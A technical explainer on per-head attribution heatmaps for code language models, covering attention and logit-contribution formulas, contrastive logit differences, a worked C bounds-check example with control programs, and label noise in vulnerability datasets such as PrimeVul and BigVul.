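# Per-head attribution heatmaps over source code: finding the attention heads behind a code model's predictions

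## Attention heads, code tokens and the two kinds of heatmap

A per-head attribution heatmap colours the pieces of a program by how much each one contributed, through a single attention head, to a language model's prediction about that program. Attention heads are small units that run in parallel inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each head moves information from some positions in a text to others, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers use these heatmaps to find which heads respond to a given property of the code, such as an unclosed bracket, and whether the model's prediction depends on those heads.

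A short C function will serve as the example throughout:

```c
int get(int *buf, int len, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= len)
        return -1;
    return buf[i];
}
```

The function reads one element of an array. Its second line is a bounds check, which tests that an index lies inside an array before the program reads or writes there. C does not do this automatically. If the programmer had typed `i > len` instead of `i >= len`, an index equal to `len` would pass the check and the function would read one element past the end.

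Suppose a user asks a language model whether this function is safe, and it answers "safe". The answer is right, but it could rest on `i >= len` or just on an `if` followed by `return -1`. If it rests on the latter, the model would probably approve the broken version too. Asking the model for its reasons does not reliably show which it used. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had two security experts read the explanations that four models wrote for 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair used memory after releasing it, and the other was the patched version. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Individual models judged both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) starts from the same concern that a practitioner who sees a model flag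 some code cannot tell a real finding from a spurious correlation in the training data. Heatmaps are an attempt to find out what a verdict rests on by examining the model's computation.

### From source text to a score for the next token

Before a model processes a program, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of character sequences that often occur together. A compiler also splits programs into tokens, but it follows the rules of the grammar, so `x+1` is always three tokens. The two sets of tokens often differ. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one tokeniser splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes nothing about the program, but the tokens become `.` and ` factorial`. Such changes can affect the model's output. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine models tested, switched between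 a correct and an incorrect answer in 6.09% of the cases where a harmless change of spacing or naming style had altered its input.

Punctuation is the worst affected, which is a problem for anyone studying brackets and comparisons. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often the right-hand edge of a punctuation mark falls in the middle of a longer token. The rate was between 50% and 68% for six of their seven tokenisers, and 16% to 33% for Gemma's. Their six programming languages did not include C, but C strings punctuation together in much the same way. So `buf[i];` might well reach a model as `buf`, `[i` and `];`, and a heatmap would then show the opening bracket and the index in a single colour.

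Software can regroup the tokens afterwards. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes a tool that shows each head's attention over generated Python code and aligns the tokens with the program's syntax tree. When a token overlaps several syntactic elements, the tool assigns it to the one with the highest priority, ranking identifiers above delimiters. This makes the display easy to read but poorly suited to locating a bracket.

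Every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google). Each layer updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A verdict on a piece of code is also a next-token prediction. The prompt ends with a question, and the possible answers "safe" and "vulnerable" each have a logit. Attribution methods usually explain the difference between these two logits, called the logit difference.

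### One head, step by step

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every head reads from it and adds something back to it. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ when it enters a layer. A head has four learned matrices, and with three of them it computes a query, a key and a value for each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are much shorter than the residual stream, often 64 or 128 numbers. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Stacking the queries and keys into matrices $Q$ and $K$ gives the whole pattern at once:

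$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$d$ is the length of a query. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, longer vectors would produce larger dot products, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. The softmax makes the entries in each row positive and scales them to add up to 1. The entry $A_{ij}$, called an attention weight, is the share that the head gives to source token $j$ when it updates position $i$. If the only tokens were `{`, `>=` and `len`, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

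The head uses these weights to average the values, and its fourth matrix brings the result back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

That vector $h_i$ is the head's whole output at position $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what the head takes from those tokens and writes. A heatmap of $A$ shows only which tokens the information comes from.

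Many newer models change the details. Llama 3, for example, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern.

### Why a single head can have a score

In the usual textbook description, the model joins the averaged values from a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the product is the sum of the heads' separate outputs. The layer adds this sum to the residual stream. A feed-forward layer, which works on each position by itself, then adds its own output $f$. The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector $x^0$ plus the outputs of every head and feed-forward layer.

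The unembedding is linear, so the sum carries through to the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in full. With $u_w$ for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $w$, and all vectors taken at the last position:

$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot x^0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_w \cdot h + \sum_{\text{feed-forward}} u_w \cdot f$$

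Each head has exactly one term, its logit contribution. Replacing $u_w$ with the column for "safe" minus the column for "vulnerable" turns this term into the head's contribution to the logit difference.

The formula omits the normalisation step before the unembedding, in which the model divides the final vector by a number that depends on the whole vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard workaround, which is to treat the divisor as a constant for one fixed input, so that it rescales every contribution equally. Switching a head off changes the divisor. A larger limitation is that the term covers only the direct route from a head to the output. If a head in layer 5 writes something that a head in layer 20 reads, the prediction may depend on the layer 5 head even if that head's own term is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues developed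 their framework on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, which have far fewer indirect routes than a real code model.

### The token map and the head grid

A head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, so its logit contribution splits further, into one piece per token:

$$c_j = A_{nj}\; u_w \cdot (W_O W_V x_j)$$

where $n$ is the last position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this split to study how models recall facts, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to compare how much two parts of a prompt add to the next token's score.

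A token map colours the program's tokens by $c_j$ for a single head. It shows where in the program that head's contribution came from, such as `>=` or `return`. A head grid omits the program's tokens and has layers on one axis and heads on the other, with one number in each cell. It helps in deciding which heads to examine more closely. Cells are usually labelled by layer and head, so L30H0 is head 0 in layer 30. Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers of 8 heads, so its grid has 208 cells.

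When the heatmaps show logit contributions, the values in a head's token map add up exactly to that head's cell in the grid. Attention weights add up to 1 for every head, so a grid of their totals would be a single colour. Ranking heads by attention therefore requires some other summary. Al Atiiq and colleagues, for example, combine each head's largest weight with a measure of how spread out its attention is.

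Token maps also differ in which part of $A$ they show. To explain a verdict one needs the row for the last position, which holds the weights from that position back to every earlier token. Esmaeili and Fard's "attention mass" runs down a column instead, adding up what a token receives from all the tokens after it:

$$AM_h(t_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} A_h(j,i)$$

The divisor is the same for every token, but tokens near the end have few later tokens to receive attention from, so they tend to look unimportant whatever the head does.

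### Encoder models and decoder models

Much of the early work on attention in code used encoder models such as CodeBERT, which Microsoft researchers released in 2020 and based on the design of the language model BERT. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) cites several of these studies, including *An exploratory study on code attention in BERT*. In an encoder, every token can attend to all the others, before or after it. CodeBERT was trained largely to fill in hidden tokens, and it can't classify a function until someone adds a small classifier on top and trains it on labelled functions.

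Nearly all the models that now write and review code are decoders, which learn by predicting the next token. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example function, an encoder can use the check on the second line when it updates `len` on the first, but a decoder cannot. Information from the check has to move forward to the position where the verdict appears, which is why the last row of $A$ matters so much.

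The additive score also works less well in older models. Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers normalised the output of each block, while modern ones normalise the input. Each block in a BERT-type model therefore rescales the outputs of earlier heads, so the simple sum above no longer holds. This makes a finding about a CodeBERT head little more than a reason to look for something similar in a current decoder. That decoder's internals must also be accessible, because TokenScope needs the attention weights, which companies that sell access to closed models seldom provide.

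### Looks at, contains, drives

Saying that a head "tracks bounds checks" may mean any of three things. It may mean that the head's attention weight on the check's `>=` is high. It may mean that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the head's activations (the numbers it computes), can tell correct checks from faulty ones. Or it may mean that the head drives the prediction, so that changing its output changes the verdict. None of these claims guarantees another, so each needs its own evidence.

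An attention map shows where a head looks, and it can match a programmer's intuition while misdescribing what the model used. In the small calculation above, `{` had a weight of 0.67 and `>=` had 0.24. Suppose that, at full weight, the value from `{` would add 0.1 to the logit difference and the value from `>=` would add 4. Their contributions are then about 0.07 and 0.98, so the token with most of the attention accounts for very little of the effect. Real heads routinely give most of their attention to tokens that contribute little, called attention sinks, usually the first token of the text. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes the common practice of treating attention weights as an "attribution map", a rough guide to which tokens matter. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the dispute over this practice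 back to 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction.

Probes have a similar weakness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features (individual directions in the residual stream) and removed groups of them while the model answered "True" or "False". Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of the answers, against 1% for random features. Removing an equal number that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27%. The experiment tested features rather than heads, but there is no obvious reason why a probe on a head's output would be more reliable.

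*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count very well from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, such a replacement did change the answer, but probes recovered little about the count, so a researcher who used only probes would have picked the wrong layer.

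Sometimes the heads that attend to a relevant token also influence the model's output. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies heads in translation models that attend to the linguistically relevant word, and shows that increasing this attention improves the translations. Establishing this required the intervention, because a heatmap of the same heads would have looked the same if the extra attention had no effect.

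## Choosing the prediction to explain and the programs to compare

A heatmap divides one number among tokens or heads, so somebody has to pick the number first. Using the logit of the predicted token tends to produce uninformative maps. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it completes with "barking", and measured how much each word contributed. Standard methods usually found that the word just before the prediction contributed most. Here that word is "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but supports "crying" as much as "barking". When they explained the score of "barking" minus the score of "crying", "dog" stood out. When they replaced "crying" with "walking", "stop" stood out.

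They also tried sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter. Subtracting a rival token made the maps agree better with that word, while single-token maps did not always beat random scores. The improvement was usually larger when the word was further from the prediction, which is encouraging for code, where a verdict may come dozens of tokens after the check it depends on. The benefit to human readers was modest. Ten graduate students guessed GPT-2's choice between two tokens 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with a single-token map and 65.6% with a contrastive one.

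### Logits, logit differences and probabilities

A single logit also has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's output unchanged, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. What can carry meaning is the change in one token's logit between two runs, and *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) ranks heads by such a change. Confusingly, that paper calls the quantity a "logit difference". The usual meaning, and the one here, is two tokens' logits in the same run:

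$$D = \text{logit}(\text{No}) - \text{logit}(\text{Yes})$$

If a head raises the logits of both answers by 2 because the prompt ends in a yes-or-no question, $D$ doesn't change, which is what we want when studying bounds checks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference for this reason. But a rise in $D$ doesn't show whether "No" went up or "Yes" went down. If a model strongly favours "Yes", almost any damage to a head that flattens the model's output will raise $D$, and the head will look as if it supported "Yes". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

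Probabilities are easier to read than logits but harder to divide among heads, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They used activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, and flagged heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. L11H10, a head already known to hurt the answer, was flagged when they measured effects by logit difference but not when they used probability. "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered prompt, so no head could lower it by more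 than that, and L11H10's effect of −0.022 fell short of the −0.027 cut-off.

Probabilities are still useful as a check. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that they show how the answer tokens compare with the rest of the vocabulary. A model might give "No" a far higher logit than "Yes" but be about to output "The", in which case $D$ compares two tokens when the model would output neither.

### Scoring whole continuations

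When a model writes code, a safe version and a vulnerable one may differ in many places, with no single pair of rival tokens to subtract. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, use a log-likelihood margin instead. They feed the model a prompt $p$ followed by a finished continuation $r$ of $T$ tokens, and record the probability it gives to each token in turn. This is teacher forcing: the model scores a fixed text and generates nothing. Averaging the logarithms gives a score for the continuation, and the margin is the safe score minus the vulnerable one:

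$$\mathcal{L}(r \mid p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t}), \qquad \delta = \mathcal{L}(r_{\text{safe}} \mid p) - \mathcal{L}(r_{\text{vuln}} \mid p)$$

Without the division by $T$, longer code would nearly always score lower, which would count against safe versions that add a check. But the division also shrinks the effect of a difference in a single token. If two 40-token continuations differ in one operator, and the model's log-probabilities for the two operators differ by 2, the margin is only 0.05, ignoring any effect on later tokens.

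The larger problem is that $\delta$ includes every difference between the two texts, relevant or not. Yan and Yao sampled Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4.1 grade how much the two programs in each pair differed. Among the 4,260 pairs whose programs came from the same prompt, only 6% to 9% were minimal edits, depending on the type of flaw. For another 5,082 pairs, they took the vulnerable program from a prompt that asked for insecure code, such as code that skips input validation. The model then scored both programs after the ordinary prompt, so part of $\delta$ may reflect how poorly the vulnerable program fits a prompt that didn't ask for it.

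For next-token completion, a logit difference works well if the predicted token has an obvious rival. For a prompt that ends in `if (i`, this could be the logit of ` <` minus the logit of ` <=`. If no rival stands out, one can compare a single logit between two programs instead. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the right measure is the logit difference between the two answer tokens. The margin suits generated code whose versions differ in many places, but if they differ at only one token, the logit difference at that token is a sharper measure.

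A verdict the model gives immediately is also a different prediction from one it gives after written reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that zeroing three heads in Gemma-4-26B, a model that handles images as well as text, reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual matching task to chance. With the same heads zeroed, the model was right 100% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. A heatmap of the direct answer would therefore have explained the reasoned answer poorly.

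### The worked example

From here on, the example is a simpler version of the earlier `get` function:

```c
int get(const int *a, size_t n, size_t i) {
    if (i < n) return a[i];
    return -1;
}
```

The second program is the same except that it has `i <= n`. In the prompt, we state that `a` has `n` elements, ask whether the function can read past the end of the array, and request "Yes" or "No" with nothing before it. The number to explain is $D$, logit(No) minus logit(Yes). It should be positive for the first program and negative for the second, which reads one element past the end when `i` equals `n`.

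One comparison is enough because `i` and `n` have type `size_t`, C's unsigned type for sizes, and so can't be negative. If a caller passes −1, C converts it to the largest value the type can hold, which fails `i < n` whatever `n` is. With plain `int` parameters, −1 would pass the check and the function would read memory just before the array. "No" would still be the right answer to a question about the end of the array, but the function would be unsafe, and nobody could tell whether the model had answered that question or one about safety in general.

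The example needs a second program for comparison. Suppose $D$ is 3.0 for `i < n` and 2.2 for `i <= n`, and the model answers "No" both times. Only the difference of 0.8 depends on the operator, but a map of the first program alone would divide up the whole 3.0. The rest might come from a general bias towards "No" or from the function looking tidy.

Comparing two inputs reveals only the components that respond to the difference between them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to which person is named, but misses those that only register that the answer is a country. Similarly, the `<` and `<=` pair will miss a head that detects a check regardless of whether the check is correct. The choice of pair also changed what Zhang and Nanda found with the John and Mary sentence. When they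 changed the second "John", they missed most of the three heads known to copy the right name to the output, but when they changed the two names in the first clause, almost every variant of their method found all three.

### Control programs

Even a one-operator pair leaves several explanations open. The control programs below each change the safe version in one further way.

| Control | Change | Right answer | Rival explanation it excludes |
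|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | `k < count` | No | The verdict depends on the familiar names `i` and `n` |
| Reordered comparison | `n > i` | No | It depends on the `<` character, or on the index coming first |
| Unrelated check | `m < n`, still returning `a[i]` | Yes | Any comparison with `n` passes for a bounds check |
| Check deleted | `return a[i];` always runs | Yes | The model says "No" to any short, tidy function |
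| Padding | A comment with as many tokens replaces the deleted check | Yes | The change in $D$ comes from a shorter program or shifted positions |

The first two each need a faulty version, with `k <= count` and `n >= i` respectively. The third needs an extra parameter `m`, so every version should include `m`, even if it doesn't use it.

These controls don't rule out a head that merely responds to `=`, because the faulty operator contains an equals sign and the safe one does not in the original, renamed and reordered pairs. Inverting the check rules this out, since `if (i >= n) return -1; return a[i];` is safe and the same code with `i > n` is not. It also helps to ask the reverse question, whether every read stays inside the array, so that "Yes" becomes the safe answer. Otherwise, a head that promotes the word "No" could be mistaken for a safety detector.

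Controls that keep the right answer the same can also help to locate heads. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses lists that pair entities with attributes and end by repeating one entity. Swapping the order of the pairs doesn't change the right answer, but a head that carries the position of the match will point to the wrong attribute if its output is taken from the other list. L0H3 and L0H6 stood out in this test. A second test swaps only the attributes, which changes the right answer, to find heads that carry the attribute itself. The reordered comparison could similarly separate heads that follow the order of the operands from heads that follow their meaning.

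### Tokens that do not line up

Whether `<` and `<=` each take up one token depends on the tokeniser and the surrounding characters. If `<=` is split into `<` and `=`, the faulty program is one token longer and every token after the operator shifts by one position. A position-by-position comparison of the two maps then compares `n` with `=`, and patching at those positions copies information into the wrong place. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by swapping in text with the same number of tokens and using only single-token names. For code, it is safest to print both token sequences before running anything, then adjust the spacing or pad the shorter program until their positions line up.

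$D$ should also use whichever form of each answer the model would produce after the prompt, because "No" and " No", with a leading space, are usually different tokens with different logits.

### Pairs that the model gets wrong

If a model answers "No" for both the vulnerable and patched versions of a function, it has no correct distinction to explain. Ding, Fu and colleagues found that this was the usual outcome in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset. They fine-tuned StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on such pairs. It labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. Today's best models are much stronger, but studies of attention heads tend to use small open models.

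Zhang and Nanda divide each head's effect by the gap in $D$ between the two prompts, so a score of 1 means the head accounts for the whole gap. A weak distinction brings the gap close to zero, and dividing by it inflates noise, turning trivial effects into large scores.

One remedy is to discard the failures. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, keeps only pairs in which the original answer is correct and removing the relevant object makes the answer worse. This guards against answers that are correct only because the model tends to say "yes". However, the findings apply only to cases the model handles well, so any heatmap should appear with the number of discarded pairs.

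### Noisy labels in real datasets

Handwritten pairs are clean but artificial, so the natural next step is to use real vulnerabilities. Many vulnerability datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but fixes often also change code that isn't vulnerable. For the PrimeVul paper, Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 "vulnerable" functions from several datasets by hand and took figures for four others from an earlier audit. The share of correct labels was 24% in CodeXGLUE, 25% in BigVul and 60% in DiverseVul. SVEN, which experts had labelled by hand, reached 94% but has only 803 vulnerable functions. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable if it is the only one the fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw points to it. Labels from the first rule were 86% correct, and labels from the second were 92% correct.

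*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested such labels by running the code. For each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets, an AI agent rebuilt the old version of the program and tried to trigger the flaw. It confirmed a defect in 40% of the functions from BigVul, 56% from DiverseVul and 92% from PrimeVul. These figures are closer to minimums than to accuracy rates, because 22% of all cases remained undecided. In one BigVul example, a fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and all four were labelled vulnerable. Only one had the defect, and the changes to the other three just added debugging messages.

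With labels like BigVul's, a head that separates "vulnerable" from "safe" functions may only be separating code that security patches touch from code that they don't. PrimeVul is much better, but its paired functions need share only 80% of their text, which leaves room for many unrelated edits. Al Atiiq and colleagues used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe PrimeVul functions, but a balanced sample isn't a set of pairs, and the two groups may still differ in length or coding style. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) warns that "safe" labels may also be wrong, because untouched functions may contain flaws nobody has found yet.

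Even correct labels may not be enough. Zhang and Chen cite an earlier audit in which Risse and colleagues judged 104 functions from BigVul and DiverseVul to be truly vulnerable, but considered none of them decidable from the function's body alone. A token map of such a function cannot highlight the deciding evidence, because it is elsewhere in the program. The worked example would have the same problem if the prompt did not state that `a` has `n` elements.

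## Scoring tokens from the forward pass: attention, value size and logit contribution

The next step after choosing a prediction and a pair of programs is to score every token. Three scores need only a forward pass, the ordinary run in which the model reads the prompt and produces its logits. The attention weight measures how strongly a head attends to a token. Multiplying it by the size of the vector that the head takes from the token better indicates how much information the head moves. The logit contribution also accounts for whether that vector pushes the prediction towards "No" or "Yes".

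### The raw attention weight

The simplest score for token $j$ is $A_{nj}$, the attention weight it receives from the prompt's last position $n$. The model already computes this weight, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Fast implementations of attention often don't store the full matrix $A$, but software can recompute row $n$ from that position's query and the stored keys.

An attention weight doesn't measure what the head takes from the token, so attention sinks dominate many of these maps. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of the heads in a GPT-2 model gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest makes the map easier to read, but a head that is doing almost nothing on this prompt then looks as active as any other.

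Raw attention weights carry usable information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the weights of many heads as features and learns how to combine them from experiments that remove parts of the input. The combined score is about as good as those from methods that need much more computation. However, the removal experiments show which heads are reliable, and a single head's attention map doesn't contain that information.

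### Weight times value size

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that a head actually adds up for each token:

$$s_j = \left\lVert A_{nj}\, W_O W_V x_j \right\rVert = A_{nj} \left\lVert W_O W_V x_j \right\rVert$$

The double bars mean the vector's length, or norm. Most current models normalise $x_j$ before it enters a head, so it is easiest to use the value $v_j = W_V x_j$ that the model has already computed. The only extra step is multiplying each value by $W_O$, which takes little compute compared with the forward pass.

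They tested the score on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give a lot of attention to punctuation and to a special token that separates two passages. These tokens contributed little when scored by weight times length. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, so the heads that attended to it most tended to take the shortest vectors from it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words. This is probably because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, and weight placed on a token with a short vector has little effect on the head's output. Elhage and colleagues scale their attention maps for the same reason, but by the length of $v_j$ before $W_O$ is applied. The two versions will disagree wherever $W_O$ shrinks some values more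 than others.

The vectors that BERT's heads read from common words were also shorter. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and almost none with attention weight. Brackets and semicolons are among the most common tokens in C, so if code models behave the same way, punctuation will look fainter with this score than in a raw attention map.

Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, compared the two scores on code. They ran CodeBERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets and averaged each score by token type. The special tokens at the start and end of the input received the most attention, as in BERT, but they contributed less than identifiers and symbols when measured by weight times length.

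Saad and Sharma then asked which score better matches the structure of a program. They rescaled the weighted lengths to run from 0 to 1, kept every pair of tokens that scored above 0.3, and counted how often the two tokens had the same parent in the syntax tree. These are the results on Python for the best head in each layer:

| Layer | Attention weight | Weight times length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
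| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

Weight times length did better in most layers, often by a wide margin. The text lists layer 10 both among the layers where it did better and among the exceptions, with different figures each time. I would not read too much into the size of the gaps.

The two scores have different distributions, so a cut-off of 0.3 may keep many more pairs for one than for the other. Agreement with a syntax tree also doesn't show that CodeBERT uses those tokens to make its predictions.

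The length also doesn't indicate the vector's direction. A long vector might favour "No", favour "Yes", or carry something unrelated to the question, such as a variable's type, and $s_j$ is positive in every case. A follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), adds the parts of the attention block that the 2020 score omits. This helps measure how much a position's vector changes, but still doesn't connect the vector to an answer.

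### Logit contribution by source token

The logit contribution introduced earlier, $c_j = A_{nj}\,(W_O W_V x_j)\cdot u$, makes this connection. Here $u = u_{\text{No}} - u_{\text{Yes}}$, the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors.

A positive $c_j$ favours "No" and a negative one favours "Yes". Papers usually call this kind of score direct logit attribution (DLA). *Summing Up the Facts* calls the version split by token "DLA by source token".

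The logit contribution takes even less computation than the length. Software can multiply $u$ by the transpose of $W_O$ once per head, which gives a vector with the same number of dimensions as a value vector, and then take its dot product with each token's value vector. This also works with grouped-query attention, because heads that share values still have their own $W_O$ and so get their own scores.

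Here is how the three scores might look for one head on the safe version of the C function, which has `if (i < n)`. The numbers are invented. "At full weight" means what the token would supply if it received all of the head's attention.

| | First token | `<` | `n` after `<` | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Vector length at full weight | 0.3 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
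| Weight times length | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Logit contribution at full weight | 0.01 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Logit contribution | 0.007 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The attention map is darkest on the first token, the length map on `n`, and the logit contribution map on `<`. The contributions add up to 0.427, which is the head's value in the head grid. `<` supplies 94% of this total, while the first token supplies less than 2% despite receiving 70% of the attention. If $D$ is 3.0, the head directly accounts for about a seventh of it.

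This doesn't yet show that the head distinguishes a correct check from a faulty one. If it also adds 0.40 from `<=` in the other program, it may respond to comparisons in general.

The sign of a head's logit contributions can reverse how we should interpret the head. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that places digits in a Sudoku grid. One head attends to digits already placed in the middle columns. It lowers the logits of digits that a column already contains and raises those of missing digits. Its attention map would look the same if it copied the placed digits instead.

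### Handling the final normalisation

Before the unembedding, the model normalises the final vector $x$:

$$\operatorname{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. The standard workaround treats $\sigma$ as a constant, so the score uses $(\gamma\odot u)/\sigma$ in place of $u$. With LayerNorm, the score also subtracts the mean from each head's output, and $\beta$ adds a fixed amount to $D$ that doesn't come from any head.

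Leaving out $\sigma$ doesn't change the pattern of a map, but $\sigma$ differs between prompts, so it matters when comparing the `<` and `<=` programs. Leaving out $\gamma$ is riskier, because $\gamma$ stretches some dimensions more than others and omitting it can change which head ranks first. Some papers, such as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, leave layer normalisation out of their formulas entirely.

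Removing a head's output also changes $\sigma$, and Baroni and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's logit contribution. On average, the logit contribution differed from the actual change by 49% of the size of that change. In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

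The error may be smaller for a logit difference. If removing a head makes $\sigma$ 2% smaller, a logit of 20 rises by about 0.4 from the rescaling alone, but a difference of 3 rises by only 0.06. Even so, a logit contribution is a poor substitute for an ablation when the exact size of an effect matters.

Splitting a probability requires a different method. *IG-Lens* (2026) gives an exact split, but it uses gradients and divides the probability among layers rather than heads.

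### Heads that attention-based detection misses

To answer "No", the model must turn `<` into a word that appears nowhere in the function. Gema, Alex and Minervini studied a similar problem in prose in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026). Each prompt hid a short fact in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text, followed by a question that the model could answer only by understanding the fact. In their illustration, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki", a person's name.

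An older method identifies heads whose most-attended token is in the fact and matches the token the model produces. This works when the model copies its answer, but on these questions the top head's average score fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

Gema and colleagues' method, LOCOS, uses logit contributions instead. For a fact of $m$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, a head's score is

$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{fact}} c_j \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{fact}} c_j$$

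averaged over the answer tokens, with $u$ set to the unembedding vector of the correct token alone. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the fact. In an example with made-up numbers, a 12-token fact contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. That is only 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5. For code, the bounds check could take the place of the fact.

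They then tested the ranking by replacing the chosen heads' queries with an average query, so that the heads no longer selected tokens by content. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads that the older method ranked highest reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. With the LOCOS heads disabled, simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts stayed near normal, so the damage was fairly specific to retrieval.

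Part of this advantage came from the comparison with the rest of the text. When the researchers kept that comparison but replaced $c_j$ with plain attention weights, disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the score to 0.148, which gave about half of the improvement over the older method. Logit contributions did better than this attention-only version on three of the six models, about equally well on two, and worse on Gemma-3-27B. On that model, disabling 20 heads gave a score of 0.369 when the heads were selected by logit contributions and 0.118 when they were selected by attention.

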